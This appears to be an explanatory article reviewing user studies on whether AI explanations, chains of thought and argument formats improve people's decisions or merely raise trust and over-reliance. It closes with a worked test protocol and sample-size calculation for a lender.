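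The two methods also differ in who can do the work. An AI company's customer can attach a solver to any model that writes formal statements well enough. Building an attribution graph requires access to the network's internals and a trained replacement model, which is expensive to produce. Lindsey and colleagues report that a practised researcher can then understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting the time spent on interventions.

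The two methods could work together, since a graph might show why a language model mistranslated a requirement. VERDICT's translation errors affected ten decisions in the TREC test. Graphs for all ten would take 10 to 20 hours, and at the success rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, two or three would give a satisfying explanation. Correcting the ten translations would be quicker unless the same mistake kept coming back.

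## Testing whether the explanation helps people

Even a chain of reasoning that matches the computation exactly may not help the person who reads it. A loan officer might skim it, misunderstand it, or take its length as a sign that the system was careful. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions she makes with and without it.

### Liking an explanation and deciding well

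Researchers measure several things that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is whether people like an explanation. Understanding is whether they can work out how the system behaves, for example by predicting its next move, as the people who watched the StarCraft agent did. Trust is their belief that the system will serve them well. The accuracy of the joint decision is how often the person gets the right answer after seeing the system's answer.

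An explanation can improve some measures of helpfulness and leave others unchanged. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned SHAP scores into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the scores in 93 per cent of cases and tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but they were no more likely to agree with its decisions.

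Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed their habits and feelings with a chatbot that displayed supportive "thinking", expert-sounding "thinking" or none. The display affected how empathetic the chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. Such conversations have no correct answers to check against, so the ratings can't show whether the trust was deserved.

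*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Someone may distrust a system and still follow it because they have no alternative. Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting the system's output when it is right.

### More acceptance, fewer correct decisions

Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and users who reject a wrong answer always find the right one:

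| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected and corrected | 10 | 5 |
| Total accepted | 86 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 84 |

With explanations, people accept eight more answers and make two more mistakes. A company that measured only acceptance would think the explanations had worked.

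The result depends on how often the system is right. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, but the system was right in 95 cases out of 100, the explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from about 93 to 95. At an accuracy of about 87 per cent, they would make no difference to that number. Researchers should therefore report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, so that readers can work out what would happen with a more or less accurate system.

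Researchers can't tell from these counts whether the system influenced anyone, because a person who accepts a right answer may have already reached it herself. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 dealt with this by asking people to answer first, then showing them the system's answer and letting them revise their own. Researchers can then count how often people abandon a wrong answer for the system's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the system's is wrong. But a loan officer who has to answer first may think harder than she would at work, where the system's decision is already on her screen.

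### The usual effect on reliance

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The auditors who found justifications persuasive may have responded the same way.

Marusich and colleagues found much the same with a language model. They gave 320 people 20 cases each and asked them to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time, and learned after each case whether their own choice was correct. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

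The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed GPT-4o more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), and a later analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

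Other results are mostly null. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on rules or influential inputs often did not improve decisions more than the prediction alone did. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that explanations had a positive effect on reliance, whether they listed influential inputs, showed similar examples, or did both.

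A few experiments did find benefits. Marusich and colleagues mention one at an art festival, where explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking task. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display on the Effective Use of LLM-based Analytics*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025) gave 84 people an assistant for analysing data. Displaying its chain of thought helped them get a faithful picture of the data, which seemed to help them with the task. *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 96 people. Explanations took less mental effort when people could ask for them than when they appeared automatically, and the lower effort was associated with more trust and better performance.

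### False trust in a language model's answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of explanation that chatbots display. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they had to judge the answer largely by the explanation shown with it.

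Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, of which four were right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were a random selection. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- The first group saw only the question and the answer.
- The second also saw DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought, which the study calls a reasoning trace.
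- The third saw a summary of that chain by another model.
- The fourth saw an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards.
- The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

The study defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgments that were correct |
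|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, which contradicts their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increased it. People who read the chain of thought accepted wrong answers about as often as that group did, and accepted many more right ones. Only the one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. The summaries and the arguments for and against both improved on the answer alone for right and wrong answers, although Palod and colleagues claim that only the arguments for and against did.

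The statistical tests compared the for-and-against group with each of the others. The for-and-against group judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument (p = 0.017). The differences in the other ten comparisons of people's judgments could have been due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers in total, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, but the largest difference from the for-and-against group was 11 points.

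The for-and-against group and the chain-of-thought group were about equally accurate, but only because half the system's answers were wrong. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, the chain-of-thought group would judge 72 per cent of answers correctly and the for-and-against group 66 per cent.

### Explanations that seem unhelpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83 per cent of the time and the chain of thought 56.5 per cent. Yet a different model had written the argument afterwards, while the chain of thought came from the model that gave the answer. Even so, such chains often fail tests of faithfulness.

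The percentages that Palod and colleagues report for the chain of thought correspond to these counts:

| Opinion of the chain | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When people found a chain of reasoning helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, and 56 per cent of their judgments were correct. They were more suspicious when they found it unhelpful, and 67 per cent of those judgments were correct.

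Palod and colleagues warn against concluding that the unhelpful chains were better explanations. Poor explanations made people trust the answers less, which helped them because most of the answers in this group were wrong. With a system that is nearly always right, the same distrust would mostly make people reject correct answers. The order of the questions is another reason for caution, since some people may have called a chain helpful because they had already decided to accept its answer.

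### Mistakes that readers miss

People often miss mistakes even when someone asks them to look. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgment by an AI system about a picture and a short text, along with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had tampered with some of the chains, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error:

| Change to the chain | People who reported an error |
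|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| An essential step removed | 39.4% |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |

Missing steps, such as an omitted branch manager's note, were the hardest fault to notice and the most common one in ordinary chains from the six models that Park and colleagues examined. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict (r = 0.82).

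In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried breaking the reasoning into steps that people can check separately. In the study, 80 people checked a language model's solutions to four school maths problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. One group read an ordinary chain of thought. The other read steps that each stated a goal, its premises and a result, and could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on.

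The second group rated its format as more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). However, it judged only 62 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent in the group with the ordinary chain. That difference was not significant, but there was no sign of an improvement. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one of the mistakes, compared with 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one.

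Schröppel suggests that length may be the cause. In tests of the two formats, the self-contained steps made the model's output about three times as long, partly because each step had to repeat information from earlier ones.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a general account of such results, in which people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, most people will either do the task themselves or accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than redoing the task. Their experiments used mazes, in which following a marked path is easier than finding one. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a correct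 answer all affected over-reliance.

Suppose a system is wrong in one case out of 20, and each mistake that gets through takes an hour to repair. Checking a case thoroughly then saves an average of 60/20 = 3 minutes of repair time. Redoing the task takes 10 minutes and reading a long chain of thought takes 8, so neither is worthwhile. But if the explanation points to one figure that the user can compare with a bank statement in a minute, checking it saves her time. If a mistake took four hours to repair, checking would save 12 minutes on average, and even redoing the task would be worthwhile.

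As an example of how the stakes affect reliance on AI, Raees and Papangelis say people are less likely to over-rely on it for an email to their boss, where a mistake could be embarrassing, than for deciding whether a tweet sounds positive or negative.

This hypothesis could explain several of the disappointing results. Schröppel's format made each step easier to check but gave people more to read. Nothing in a student's file can prove that she will pass, so the explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment gave people little to verify. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants would struggle to check, which makes their study a better test of persuasion than of checking. In data analysis, by contrast, a user can often see from the chain that the assistant has averaged the wrong column. But none of these studies set out to compare the effort of checking with the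 effort of redoing the task, so they are only indirect evidence.

Another approach is to make it harder for people to accept an answer without thinking. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", for example by making people give their own answer before they saw the system's. This reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately. But according to Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (2025) found that several similar measures reduced over-reliance on language models without making people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

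### Evidence for and against several options

Most explanations defend a single recommendation. In 2023 Miller, who had earlier surveyed how people explain things to one another, proposed what he called evaluative AI. The person considers several options, and the system supplies evidence for and against each of them without recommending one. For the damp bungalow, such a system might display:

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
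|---|---|---|
| Leaking pipe | A water pipe runs through this wall | The water meter does not move when the taps are off |
| Condensation | The room is cold | The stain grows after rain, even with the windows open |
| Blocked gutter | The stain is near the top and grows after rain | None so far, but nobody has looked at the gutter |

When a system shows the evidence for and against each possible cause, an owner who knows that her water meter is stuck can discount its reading as evidence against a leaking pipe. She would be less likely to do so if the system gave a blocked gutter as the cause and listed only the reasons for thinking so. But this approach takes more effort and is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to weigh the evidence. The system still selects which evidence to show.

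Palod and colleagues' study comes close to testing this idea with its for-and-against group, whose members accepted the fewest wrong answers. But they saw arguments only about the answer the system had already recommended. The arguments against it could also lack substance. For one integral that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer listed mistakes someone might make in such a calculation but pointed to none in this one. Evidence about the particular case, such as the meter reading, might help people more.

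Arguments against a right answer may also confuse people who already know it. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they correctly judged 80 per cent of the system's answers when given no explanation and 61.5 per cent when given arguments for and against. These figures come from a small part of the data, and the difference may be due to chance.

### A short test protocol

A lender could test explanations on its own loan officers as follows:

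1. Assign the officers at random to four groups. The first works without the system, the second sees the system's decision, and the third sees the decision and the explanation. The fourth sees the decision and an equally long argument for it, written by a model that has no information about how the system decided. If the fourth group does as well as the third, the real explanation adds nothing beyond a fluent argument. To choose between formats, the lender could add the groups that Fernandes et al. (2026), in *Explaining Too Much*, compared, which saw the answer alone, the full reasoning or a summary.
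2. Give each officer ten cases that the system got right and ten that it got wrong under the lender's own rules. Some of the errors should be visible in the explanation, such as a car loan that the applicant has repaid. Others should not be, such as a missing fact.
3. Have half the officers in the groups with the system record their own decision before they see the system's. This shows how often the system changes their minds, and comparing the two halves shows whether answering first affects the result.
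4. Measure how many right and wrong decisions the officers accept, how many of their final decisions are correct, and how long they take. Then test their understanding by asking them to predict the system's decision in new cases. Ask about satisfaction and trust last, and choose the main measure before the experiment starts.
5. Adjust the results for the system's real accuracy. If a is that accuracy, R the share of right decisions that officers accept and W the share of wrong ones that they reject and correct, the expected share of correct decisions is aR + (1 − a)W. Since officers may become suspicious when half the cases are wrong, repeat the test with a realistic number of errors.

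The number of officers depends on the smallest effect that would matter to the lender. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in the share of wrong decisions accepted from 50 to 40 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of judgments of wrong decisions in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² = 384

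Ten judgments by the same officer provide less information than ten by different officers, because some people are more trusting than others. If the correlation between one officer's judgments is 0.1, the lender has to multiply n by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs 730 judgments, which takes 73 officers per group and 292 officers in total.

The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 used members of the public or online workers, who are much easier to recruit than loan officers. A smaller lender could have each officer decide some cases with the explanation and other cases without it, in random order. This needs fewer people because it compares each officer with herself.
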